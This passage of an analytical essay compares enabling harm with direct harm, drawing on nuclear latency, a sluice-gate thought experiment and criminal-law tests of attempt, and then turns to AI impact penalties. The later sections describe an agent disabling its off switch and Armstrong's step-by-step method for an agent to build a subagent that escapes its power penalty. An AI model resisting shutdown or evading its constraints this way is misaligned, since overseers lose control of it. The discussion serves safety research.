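The ability to build a nuclear bomb can affect other countries' behaviour even if no bomb is built. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, distinguishes three ways a country with this ability can deter others. It can threaten to acquire a bomb, threaten to build one and retaliate after a delay, or leave others unsure whether it already has one. In 1973, for example, Spain showed Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a message that Spain would acquire nuclear weapons unless Washington did more to protect it.

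Such threats can work even if their targets doubt they will be carried out. In the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann notes that a potential attacker has to weight the damage from retaliation by its probability. Suppose a hostile neighbour would gain 5 from an attack but face a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 1,000 in damage. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain, so the neighbour does not attack. The option has prevented a war without anyone coming close to using it. In our bound, P(X) is zero and P(R) may be near 1.

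But people can worry about an ability without reacting to it in this sense. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a nuclear device, and Iraq was trying to finish one by April. Iraq's capacity changed what the generals thought about, but the coalition still invaded in February.

To look for reactions more systematically, Fuhrmann and Tkach added nuclear latency to an existing statistical model of which countries started militarised disputes with which others from 1945 to 2000. They counted a country as latent if it had no bomb but had at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant. With the other variables at their averages, latent countries were nearly 40 per cent less likely to become targets. This association remained when they controlled for active weapons programmes. Latent countries also seemed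 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that association was no longer statistically significant after the same control.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They tested whether latency works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or mainly attracts sanctions and preventive strikes. Across a variety of military and bargaining outcomes, they found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They inferred that Iran's latency was more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them.

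The two studies disagree about whether latency benefits the country that has it, but both report that other countries treat such a country differently, which matters more here. Sanctions imposed in response to latency are an actual effect of it, just as preventing a war would be. Even small plants may change how other countries act. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found a significant correlation between whether a country has openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants and the cooperative overtures it receives from the United States.

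Fuhrmann's later *Influence Without Arms* suggests why the earlier results might conflict. It divides programmes into restrained and unrestrained ones. A programme is unrestrained if the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb, give it high priority with broad domestic support, and don't intend to turn back. Fuhrmann then uses United Nations votes to measure how similar the foreign policies were within pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he compares the change in a pair's similarity after one rival becomes latent with the change over the same period in similar pairs where neither does.

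| Programme of the rival that became latent | Change in foreign policy alignment |
|---|---|
| Restrained | 8 to 12% better, for at least six years |
| Unrestrained | 10 to 32% worse |

If the effect runs in opposite directions, a study that pools the two kinds of programme could find a benefit or a burden depending on the mix. *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of Fuhrmann (2024), also examines fatal disputes, international crises and deployments of US troops. Latent countries that show restraint have fewer crises, and those allied to the United States eventually get more American troops. Latent countries that don't show restraint deter less reliably and risk arms races and preventive attack.

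The plants are much the same in both rows of the table, but the owners differ in how likely they seem to build a bomb, and rivals apparently respond to that as well as to the capacity. This makes some sense, because a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. A rival that expects the owner to build a bomb regardless gains nothing by holding back and has a reason to strike early. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found that attacks were more likely when the attacker expected the other country to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They did not find that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

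Scholars also disagree about how close to a bomb a country should get. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a country bargaining with Washington does best with a moderate amount of latency. Fuhrmann agrees that a country very close to a bomb has trouble reassuring others, but he thinks that being closer is better for deterrence. In April 2025 he judged that Iran was well placed technologically but not politically, because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build weapons. Two months later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

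### What the nuclear evidence can establish

It is hard to tell how much of the 40 per cent reduction in disputes is due to latency. Countries that build enrichment plants tend to be richer and more industrial than those that don't, and statistical controls may not capture every difference that matters. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings "far from definitive" and say they have shown a correlation. A given pair of countries rarely has a dispute in any one year, so the reduction changes the probability for that pair only slightly, though it may add up over many pairs and decades.

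Comparing changes over time controls for fixed differences between countries, but it assumes that the pairs would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Suppose two rivals are already settling their quarrel. They will probably start to vote more alike at the United Nations, and the one with the enrichment plant will have less reason to race for a bomb. The settling of the quarrel would then cause both the restraint and the closer alignment. A worsening quarrel could likewise cause both a race for a bomb and diverging votes. So some of the contrast in the table may come from whatever made the programmes restrained or unrestrained.

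Another problem, Fuhrmann notes, is that the theory concerns how other countries perceive a programme, but his data record what its owner was doing. Even officials within a single government can look at the same facilities and disagree about the intention behind them. He therefore treats the statistics as secondary to the book's twenty case studies. Several of these show that leaders in countries such as Brazil, Japan and Spain believed latency gave them leverage, which is good evidence of why they wanted it but weaker evidence that it worked.

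Even a perfect estimate of a new enrichment plant's effects would not separate reactions to the option it provides from the side effects of building it. A plant costs a great deal, employs engineers and may supply fuel to power stations, and other countries may react to any of this.

### When the answer is yes

If side effects, use and reactions are all unlikely to matter over the whole period in question, a large change in what is possible comes with only a small change in what happens. The gift of an ordinary key could meet this standard. Suppose Ana wants her gift to Ben to change the probability of any outcome by at most 5 percentage points in fifty years. She might allow 1 point for side effects and 2 for reactions, which leaves 2 for the chance that he ever uses the key. Ben would have to be someone who doesn't want a flood, isn't likely to start wanting one, and won't leave the key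 to someone who does.

She could make a reaction less likely by keeping the gift secret, but then the farmer wouldn't know to change the lock if he fell out with Ben. If the farmer does know about the key, he may change the lock at once. The gift will then have led to a new lock, and may no longer give Ben the ability it was meant to. A known option that goes unused causes little reaction only if the people it could harm aren't worried by it.

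Nuclear latency often fails the standard because other countries react to it, even though most countries with the technology have never built a bomb. The Netherlands probably comes closer to meeting the standard than Iran does. It enriches uranium on a large scale, and Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says that few if any foreign observers think it has a crash weapons programme. But he also lists it among the countries best placed to get leverage from their latency when the stakes are high, so the effect might not stay small in a serious crisis.

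A large new ability cannot have only a small effect when given to an ideal maximiser if it improves the agent's prospects on its own goal by a large share of the whole scale. The effect can still be small if the ability serves only goals the agent doesn't have. Relying on this requires knowing the agent's goal, and its not having used the ability so far is weak evidence about that goal if the circumstance in which it would use the ability has not yet come up.

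## Whether preparation is safer than direct action

Preparing a harm is often less dangerous than doing it, and the difference can be enormous, because a plan can still fail before it is carried out. If Ana cuts a key on Monday, meaning to flood the field on Friday, she may change her mind and throw the key in the river, or the farmer may notice her hanging around the gate. Once the gate is open and the water is moving, most of these chances are gone. But sometimes preparation is almost as dangerous as the act, and sometimes it is more dangerous.

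### Three barriers

Suppose Ben has a key and has been talking about flooding the field. Nine times in ten, someone in his position thinks better of it. If he does go to the gate, the farmer sees him and stops him nine times in ten. If he gets past the farmer and turns the key, an old iron pin still holds the gate shut nine times in ten. Each of these three barriers lets one attempt in ten through, so the chance of harm is

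0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Out of a thousand people like Ben, about 900 would drop the plan, the farmer would stop 90, the pin would stop nine, and one would flood the field. When Ana pulled out the wedge in case C, she faced none of these barriers, and the chance of a flood was close to 1.

Part of this result doesn't depend on the numbers. If Ben's key can lead to a flood only when he turns it, then

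P(flood, given the key) = P(he turns it, given the key) × P(flood, given that he turns it)

Having the key can't be more dangerous than turning it, because the probability that he turns it can't be more than 1. The two are equally dangerous if he is certain to turn it. A preparation can be more dangerous than the act it serves only if it can also lead to harm in some other way.

### Barriers that fail together

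Multiplying the three figures assumes that the barriers fail independently. They may not. On a stormy night the farmer stays indoors, high water strains the pin, and Ben feels sure that nobody will catch him. Let c be the chance that a common cause like this defeats all three barriers at once, and let r be the chance that any one of them fails when the common cause is absent. To keep each barrier's overall record at one failure in ten, we choose r so that

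c + (1 − c)r = 0.1

The chance that all three fail is then c + (1 − c)r³.

| Chance of a common cause | Chance that a given barrier fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A common cause that occurs in one in fifty attempts makes a flood about twenty times as likely. Testing the barriers one at a time would miss this, because the middle column never changes.

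*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that had four safety mechanisms when the aircraft carrying it broke up. The fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two more, so one accident left only one working. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about techniques meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared failures when similar AI models write, defend and test software. The model that writes the code may introduce a flaw that the other two also tend to overlook.

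Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the rest. In the gate example, in the table row where the common cause has a chance of 0.02, adding a fourth barrier that fails one time in ten but also gives way in a storm leaves the chance of a flood at about 0.020. Adding a barrier that fails half the time, regardless of storms, cuts it to about 0.010.

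It is also easy to mistake the steps an agent has yet to take for barriers. Rooney (2025), in *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire*, a ruling from the Crown Court in Northern Ireland, discusses the English case of R v Jones (1990). Jones climbed into his victim's car and pointed a loaded sawn-off shotgun at him, and lost the gun in the struggle that followed. His lawyer argued that he still had at least three things to do: take off the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. But a man who takes off the catch will very probably do the other two, and he needs only a moment. When the last steps are this quick and cheap, they give him little time to reconsider and give other people little time to stop him. (The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder.)

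### Other routes to harm

So far the preparation has become nearly as dangerous as the act, but it can become more dangerous if it removes a safeguard that also worked against other people or processes. Suppose Ana takes away the winch on Monday so that nobody can close the gate on Friday. Even if she never comes back, the winch will be missing if a child plays with the lock or the wedge rots. If the farmer could have used the winch to stop nine floods in ten, ten times as many floods will now go unstopped, including ones that nobody planned.

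The other possibility is that the same preparation serves many people. Suppose a locksmith publishes the pattern for a key that fits every sluice gate on the river. Ten thousand people cut one, and each has a 0.001 chance of flooding a field. The expected number of floods is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

while someone who simply opens a gate causes one flood. Each of the locksmith's readers is as unlikely to cause a flood as Ben was, yet publishing the pattern does ten times the expected damage of the direct act. The two would be equal if there were 1,000 readers. The sum also comes to ten if a single person has a key to 10,000 fields and a 0.001 chance of flooding each of them.

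The average doesn't depend on whether the key holders act independently, but the range of likely results does. If they are independent, the chance of at least one flood is over 99.99 per cent, and the total will probably be somewhere near ten. If they would all use their keys in the same riot, and the riot has a 0.001 chance of happening, there will almost certainly be no floods at all, but there is a small chance of 10,000. (As with Ben's key over fifty years, the figures also grow if people keep their keys.)

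### How courts separate preparation from attempt

Criminal courts have long had to decide when preparation ends. They want to convict people whose crimes fail, or whom the police catch just in time, without convicting everyone who planned a crime. They have tried several tests.

The strictest test for a criminal attempt requires the defendant to have done the last act that depends on him. In R v Eagleton (1854), a man supplied underweight loaves to the poor of a parish and received credit for the full weight. Rooney quotes the judges' view that this was an attempt to obtain money because it was "the last act, depending on himself". The test is fairly clear, but a defendant who meets it has no chances left to desist. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, gives an example in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009). A man creeps up behind his victim and takes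 his hands out of his pockets to strangle him, but a police officer seizes them. Under a last-act test, the man has not attempted murder.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes preferred to look for a "dangerous proximity to success". Under this test, courts consider how near the defendant came to completing the crime, how likely he was to complete it, and how serious it would have been. *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, part of an American treatise, explains that the more serious the crime, the earlier in the series of acts a court may find an attempt. This is close to multiplying the chance of a harm by its size. The same distance from success may therefore count as preparation if the crime is theft but as an attempt if it is murder.

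The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the defendant planned to end in the crime. The step must also strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from the same treatise, this test shifted attention from what the defendant still had to do to what he had already done. The Code's seven examples include lying in wait for a victim and unlawfully entering the building where the crime is to take place. Open Textbooks notes that the test is more likely to produce a conviction, because some acts that other tests might treat as preparation count as substantial steps.

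In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes a person guilty of an attempt only if he does an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and Northern Ireland has the same rule. Judges have said that the defendant need not have reached his last act or the point of no return, but must have embarked on "the crime proper". In Mason v DPP (2009), Mr Justice Nicol recounts the case of a man named Gullefer, who had bet on a greyhound that was doing badly. Gullefer climbed onto the fence and waved his arms to distract the dogs, hoping that the stewards would cancel the race and the bookmaker would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal held that he had not yet embarked on stealing the stake.

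### Geddes and Stone

Morgan (2011), in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone*, describes two cases in which an armed intruder was caught before he reached his victims. They show how far these tests can diverge. Geddes got into a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape, and took up a position in a lavatory cubicle, but he had no contact with any pupil. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1996.

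Michael Stone went to Parliament Buildings in Belfast in November 2006 to kill two politicians, Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness. He carried knives, an axe, a garrotte, an imitation pistol and several home-made explosive devices. He pushed through the front door and lit the fuse of a bag bomb, intending to cause a panic so that he could reach the debating chamber. Security guards overpowered him in the entrance. Stone claimed the attack was performance art, but the trial judge didn't believe him, and the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland upheld his convictions for attempted murder.

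| Test | Geddes | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | No attempt | No attempt |
| Dangerous proximity | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Substantial step | Probably an attempt | Probably an attempt |
| More than merely preparatory | No attempt, as the court held | Attempt, as the court held |

Only the bottom row records what courts decided. The other rows show how the tests would probably apply to the same facts.

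Geddes may have been closer to success than Stone if we count the remaining barriers. Geddes needed only a boy to come into the lavatory alone, whereas Stone had guards around him, the chamber was about 40 metres beyond the entrance steps, and protection officers were usually on the way. The court nevertheless distinguished Stone's case because he had begun to carry out his plan when he lit the fuse. It expressed no view on whether he had done enough before that. Lighting the fuse was also an attempt to remove a barrier, since a panic would have drawn people away from the chamber.

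Other decisions are hard to reconcile. Campbell was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note when police arrested him a yard from a post office, and the Court of Appeal held that he had only been preparing to rob it. But Rooney held that Sean McVeigh went beyond preparation when he got out of a car with a bomb, and particularly when he crouched under a police officer's car with it. He still had to attach the bomb and set three switches. Rooney adds that Geddes, Mason and another narrow decision are arguably inconsistent with recent ones.

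Mason told the police that a man with a knife took his Land Rover as he was opening the door to drive home. Mason was nearly twice over the alcohol limit, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to drive. Nicol held that opening the door was only preparation, though starting the engine would have been an attempt, and he accepted that the distinction was a fine one.

These tests produce different results partly because they measure different things. A last act shows that the defendant can no longer desist. Proximity to success depends on the barriers still in his way, while a substantial step is mainly evidence that he would have gone on. A court that wants to punish determined criminals has reason to care about that evidence even when success was unlikely. But under Johnston v R, a New Zealand judgment quoted in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), clear proof of intent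 can help a court decide whether an act was merely preparatory but can't turn mere preparation into an attempt.

### Making preparation a crime

Prosecutors can often avoid this question because legislatures have made some preparations separate crimes. After Geddes won his appeal, Parliament created an offence of trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence. The two men accused of helping McVeigh were also charged under an 1883 statute with possessing explosives with intent to endanger life, which prosecutors can prove without showing how close anyone got to the car. Mason also faced a lesser charge of being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit. Nicol would readily have sent that charge back with a strong indication that the lower court should convict, but the lower court had already dismissed it.

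Such offences let the police intervene while several barriers to the crime remain. They also suit tools that can be used for many crimes, because a prosecutor needn't prove which house or car the owner had in mind. The trial judge in R v Reader (1998, BAILII) thought Parliament had made it an offence to carry tools for theft in order to discourage would-be thieves from taking them out in public. It was therefore no defence that nobody had entered a car or stolen anything.

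The Law Commission once proposed a general offence of "criminal preparation" for people who had gone beyond mere preparation but had not reached the last act. It would have carried the same maximum sentence as attempt. Few of the people the Commission consulted agreed. It was especially persuaded by their objection that courts usually read the existing law broadly enough and that Parliament can fill any gaps.

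The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner object to how far this kind of law has spread. In a passage Hulme quotes, they and Patrick Tomlin describe governments criminalising "ordinarily harmless and seemingly innocent behaviour" so that the authorities can intervene early. A later article by Ashworth and Zedner, summarised by the campaign group Prevent Watch, discusses the burdens of increasingly coercive preventive laws and the threat to civil liberties. UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, a summary of their research project, raises a further concern about civil court orders that carry severe criminal penalties if broken. Such orders can amount to punishment, so governments need to justify them and set principled limits on their use.

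In the barrier calculation, if the police arrested all thousand people like Ben as soon as they had a key, they would prevent one flood and arrest about 900 people who would have dropped the plan anyway. Requiring proof of intent wouldn't solve this, because many of the 900 did mean to flood the field when they picked up the key. The case for early arrest is much stronger if the people are carrying bombs, since one success in a thousand may then be too many. Even so, a legislature that uses the size of the harm to justify early arrest has to explain why it can't add a barrier instead, such as a better lock or a licence for buying explosives.

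*Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* also makes a political objection. A government can represent its citizens only if they are independent of it, and offences that punish pure preparation or possession undermine that independence.

### What the label adds

We can now compare acts by the features that affect how dangerous they are.

| Act | Barriers left | Can anyone undo it? | Would others notice? | Who controls the next step? | Harms it makes possible |
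|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cuts a key and keeps it | Several | Yes | Probably not | Ana | One flood |
| The locksmith publishes the pattern | Several for each reader | Hardly | Yes, but too late | 10,000 strangers | Thousands of floods |
| Ana takes away the winch | One fewer than before | Yes, by replacing it | Probably | Ana, anyone else, or the river | Any flood at that gate |
| Ana opens the gate with the farmer standing at the winch | One, the farmer | Yes, for half an hour | Yes | The farmer | One flood |

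The bottom row is direct action, but it is much less dangerous than publishing the pattern. If the farmer closes the gate in time nine times out of ten, the expected number of floods is 0.1 rather than ten.

These features also affect one another. A reversible step is safer only if somebody notices it in time and is willing to reverse it. Early preparation leaves the most time for that but is the hardest to recognise, because buying a blank key looks the same whether the buyer wants to flood a field or get into his own shed. Reversal also depends on who has control. While Ana keeps the key, the farmer has one person to persuade, and she can stop on her own. Once she gives it away, changing her mind won't stop anything unless she can get the key back. Requiring several people to approve the next step adds little protection if they all rely on the same mistaken report.

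If we know all of this about an act, we seem to learn nothing more about its danger by being told that it was preparation. Imagine that Ana can either give Ben a key, with a 0.001 chance of a flood after accounting for every barrier, or press a button that has a 0.001 chance of opening the gate. If the button opens the gate, Ana has opened it, whereas giving Ben the key only enables him to open it. The farmer faces the same chance of the same flood either way.

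He might still blame her differently, and a court probably would, because Ben, unlike the button, makes a choice. The label is also useful when nobody knows the figure. If the farmer hears only that Ben has a key, he knows Ben hasn't used it yet, and with a single ordinary key there is usually still time to change the lock.

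## Penalising an AI agent for gaining ability

The farmer can try to stop Ben from getting a key even if he has no idea what Ben would do with it. Turner proposed restraining AI agents in much the same way. Under his rule, attainable utility preservation, an agent does its task but incurs the attainable-utility penalty whenever an act changes how well it could achieve the goals on a list, even if it never uses a new ability.

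This penalty is appealing because the designer doesn't have to list harmful effects or explain what people value. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do almost anything else afterwards, so its penalty is very small. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips has used up energy it will never get back, so its penalty is large. An agent that writes itself much better general-purpose planning software also gets a large penalty, because the software would help with nearly any goal, although nothing outside the computer has changed yet.

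The designer still has to decide how large a penalty is too large. Turner suggests picking a trivial act, such as running a machine that makes one paperclip, and using its penalty as the unit. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units and subtracts

scaled penalty = penalty ÷ (N × unit)

from the task score, which runs from 0 to 1. Doing nothing costs nothing, so the agent will never take an act with a scaled penalty above 1.

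### The off switch

Turner's best example has an agent in the leftmost of three squares. The list contains three equally weighted goals: to be in the left square, the centre square and the right square. A person is 95 per cent likely to switch the agent off, and once it is off it scores 0 on everything. The agent can prevent this by disabling the switch, after which it could reach any of the squares. So

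Penalty(disable) = 0.95 × ⅓ × (|0 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |0 − 1|) = 0.95

or 19/20. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone. This holds even if its task is to reach the right square and it is certain to be switched off before it gets there. (Turner keeps the figure of 1.9 for that case, though with certainty it should be 2.)

Disabling the switch moves nothing on the grid. The agent is penalised for removing a barrier to its own later acts, so this is plainly a penalty on enabling. It would also receive a penalty for switching itself off, but only 0.1, because it would lose its abilities only in the 5 per cent of cases where the person would have left it on.

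The penalty depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be switched off. If it puts the chance at only 0.1 per cent, disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of just 0.002, but the agent also has almost nothing to gain by doing so. If p is the chance of being switched off, disabling the switch can add at most p to the agent's expected task score, while the penalty is 2p with Turner's figures. If the agent then sees the person reaching for the switch, p rises sharply, and so does the penalty.

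The result depends on the budget. With three units instead of one, the penalty for disabling the switch would be about 0.67p, and an agent that stood to gain p would do it. Turner advises starting with a small budget and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. A reader warned him that people would be tempted to keep raising it, and he agreed.

### From gaining power to catastrophe

Even if the penalty works, it prevents only the disasters that agents cause by gaining power. Turner argues that most would happen this way, writing in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An unaligned goal is, roughly, one where the best way to pursue it isn't what people want.

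1. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want.
2. As long as people keep control over the future, they can still get a good deal of what they want, so they haven't suffered a catastrophe.
3. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take control away from people only because control would help it achieve its own goal.
4. An agent with no reason to gain power therefore has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

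The second step would fail for some fragile goals. Someone who valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe would lose everything they valued as soon as one shoe was tied. Turner thinks human values are less fragile, because people with energy, time and competence can usually make things better somewhere else. For the third step, he imagines an ogre and a giant who each want as much power as possible. Although they have the same goal, they fight because both need the same resources. Agents with more ordinary goals also compete for resources, but less single-mindedly.

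Turner allows for exceptions. Some unaligned goals are best served by doing nothing, an agent that wanted to hurt people would need no other reason to do so, and an AI system could set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. He says "tend" because he thinks such cases are unusual. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, isn't convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. A capable AI system could therefore cause one of them without gaining power. If she is right, the fourth step is true only of deliberate catastrophes.

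The definition in the first step also measures only what people can do, not how badly off they are. One reader noted that releasing an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would be a catastrophe by this definition, yet might still be the right choice if the alternative were an AI whose goal is to make people suffer. Turner replied that some catastrophes are worse than others.

### Do most goals reward power?

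The third step draws on theorems about power that Turner had proved before he stated the conjecture. He later spoke on the podcast AXRP (2021) about his paper on the subject, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, written with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli.

A small case shows the idea. An agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, and it can stay in either state as long as it likes. Suppose we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states in some order. An agent that cares enough about the long run will go wherever the 3 is. In four of the six possible orders the 3 is in the room, and in two it is in the shutdown state, so most reward functions favour staying on. The theorem generalises this. If the futures open after one act include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards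 favour the first act. (The acts must lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way.)

The philosopher David Thorstad raises five objections to such results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and a later paper repeats two of them and adds another. In one example, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever.

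Turner could accept this conclusion, but then designers would have an easy way to make their agents harmless. Or he could reply that a sensible agent would value the ten states about equally because they are much alike. That seems right, but it means we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states.

The newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), adds the objection that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about what it will do, because the agent maximises the rewards it has. The number of rearrangements that favour an action matters only if designers could easily have produced one of them by mistake. In the earlier paper, Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values among these four actions would favour hurting her, but this gives us no reason to worry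 about decent people.

Thorstad also thinks the theorem supports the wrong claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he has other values. Similarly, an agent might like to keep its options open, but not enough to disempower humanity. As evidence that AI systems have other values, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a system may answer a question about a plan well and still behave badly when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

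Turner and Tadepalli had offered part of a reply before Thorstad wrote. They conjectured that different reward settings would train different goals into an agent, in which case most settings would produce an agent that seeks power. Thorstad answers that this conjecture goes well beyond what they proved. Turner has since partly retreated. He now calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, and he thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally, not about the best policies for a reward function.

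Thorstad's objections weaken the prediction that AI agents will seek power more than they weaken the case for a penalty. If few agents would seek power, the penalty will seldom be needed, but it could still restrain those few. The case for the penalty depends only on the weaker claim that an agent that caused a catastrophe would do so by gaining power, and Krakovna's accidents count against that claim more directly than Dreamland does.

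### Early tests

In 2018 Turner compared an agent under his penalty with one that simply maximised its reward, using small grid worlds.

| World | What the agent is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Box | Reach the goal without pushing a box into a corner for good |
| Vase | Reach the goal without breaking a vase |
| Dog | Reach the goal without running over a moving dog |
| Burning building | Break through an obstacle only if the building is on fire |
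| Sushi | Reach the goal without stopping a person from eating |
| Conveyor belt | Take a vase off the belt and not put it back afterwards |
| Off switch | Leave the switch alone, though it will shut down within two turns |

The list of goals contained one goal for each possible state of the board. One version of the agent planned ahead with a simulator. In the dog's world, it stepped into the dog's path only near the end of its plan, because the penalty accounts for what would happen if the agent stopped moving there. Another version learned by trial and error and could compare an act only with a single turn of waiting, which caused trouble in the worlds with the dog and the off switch.

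Turner predicted that relative reachability would pass every test except the off switch. He also relayed the criticism that such tests are like using noughts and crosses to demonstrate an AI's intelligence. Turner and colleagues ran a harder test in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They used a single randomly generated goal for the penalty and reported that the agent could do its task while avoiding many side effects.

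These experiments are several years old. The agents in them had very few ways to get round a penalty, and none could build another agent.

### Building another agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an agent on a grid that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one goal, getting a robot onto a red button as soon as possible. The parts of a second robot are lying nearby. If the designer uses the stepwise baseline, the penalty compares each act with doing nothing for that turn.

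1. The agent assembles the subagent without its legs. Throughout this work it could still walk to the red button as quickly as if it had paused, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to stay still for two turns and then do whatever best serves the agent's own reward.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Because of the two idle turns, the agent's fastest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so its measured ability hasn't changed.
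4. From then on, the agent does nothing. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, and so it is always zero.

The subagent can now gain as much power as it likes. In the gate example, Ana has given a key to someone who also wants the flood, and gone home. The penalty measures only what Ana herself could do, which has not increased.

Running the comparison further into the future doesn't necessarily help. If the designer's simulation assumes that the agent will behave in a particular way, the agent can program the subagent to keep the agent's measured ability steady as long as the agent behaves that way. The agent then does something else, which frees the subagent from this restriction. The trick fails if the simulation assumes that the agent will do nothing, because the agent really does nothing.

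The penalty is harder to avoid under the plain inaction baseline, which compares the agent's ability with what it would have been if the agent had been idle from the start. Suppose the agent starts eight squares from the red button, and each step reduces the value of reaching it by a tenth. Its ability at the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, the agent's ability rises to 0.9, and it is penalised 0.47 for an ability that it never uses. If a subagent takes the same route while the agent stays where it started, the penalty is zero. But the subagent can't step on the red button without a penalty, because the goal counts any robot that reaches it.

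Armstrong's result can be put more generally. Let V₀ be the best score on some listed goal under the inaction baseline. Let V₁ be the best the agent could achieve if the subagent responds as programmed, and V₂ the best they could achieve if both of them tried. Two agents who both try can do at least as well as one who tries, so V₂ ≥ V₁. It follows that

V₀ − V₂ ≤ V₀ − V₁  
V₂ − V₀ ≥ V₁ − V₀

The first line means that limiting how much ability the agent loses also limits how much the pair loses. The second means that limiting the agent's gain doesn't limit the pair's. We still limit what the two actually bring about, because their real behaviour can't score higher than V₁. So a penalty on gaining the ability to do something becomes a penalty only on doing it, and only for the goals on the list.

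| What the penalty counts | Can a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of ability | Yes | No |
| Gains of ability | Yes | Mostly |

Krakovna's relative reachability counts losses and is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states. Turner's attainable utility preservation counts both gains and losses, but is mainly meant to stop agents becoming powerful. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of Turner's proposal much more than Krakovna's. An agent that has to avoid both gains and losses can build a subagent that it only partly controls. He compares this to keeping very little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card.

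Armstrong's more general point is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it without a subagent by restricting its own future acts. If the agent could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could take the short route past the red button without ever becoming more able to reach the button.

One obvious repair is to count the abilities of everyone the agent affects, but a reader who considered a similar change thought it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the listed goals. This would be clinginess again, applied to people's abilities. The reader thought the penalty had a loophole because it didn't distinguish subagents from people, and suspected that a robust measure would need a lot of information about who is responsible for whom. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring.

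### Measuring ability on the agent's own goal

Turner's answer to Armstrong starts from the reason an agent would build a subagent at all, which is to get more of what it wants. In 2020 he proposed using the agent's own goal for the penalty. An agent might keep its measured ability to survive or to press a red button constant while becoming far more powerful, but it can't become better at achieving its own goal without becoming better at achieving its own goal. His final formula is

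penalty = λ × max(V(act) − V(nothing), 0) ÷ L

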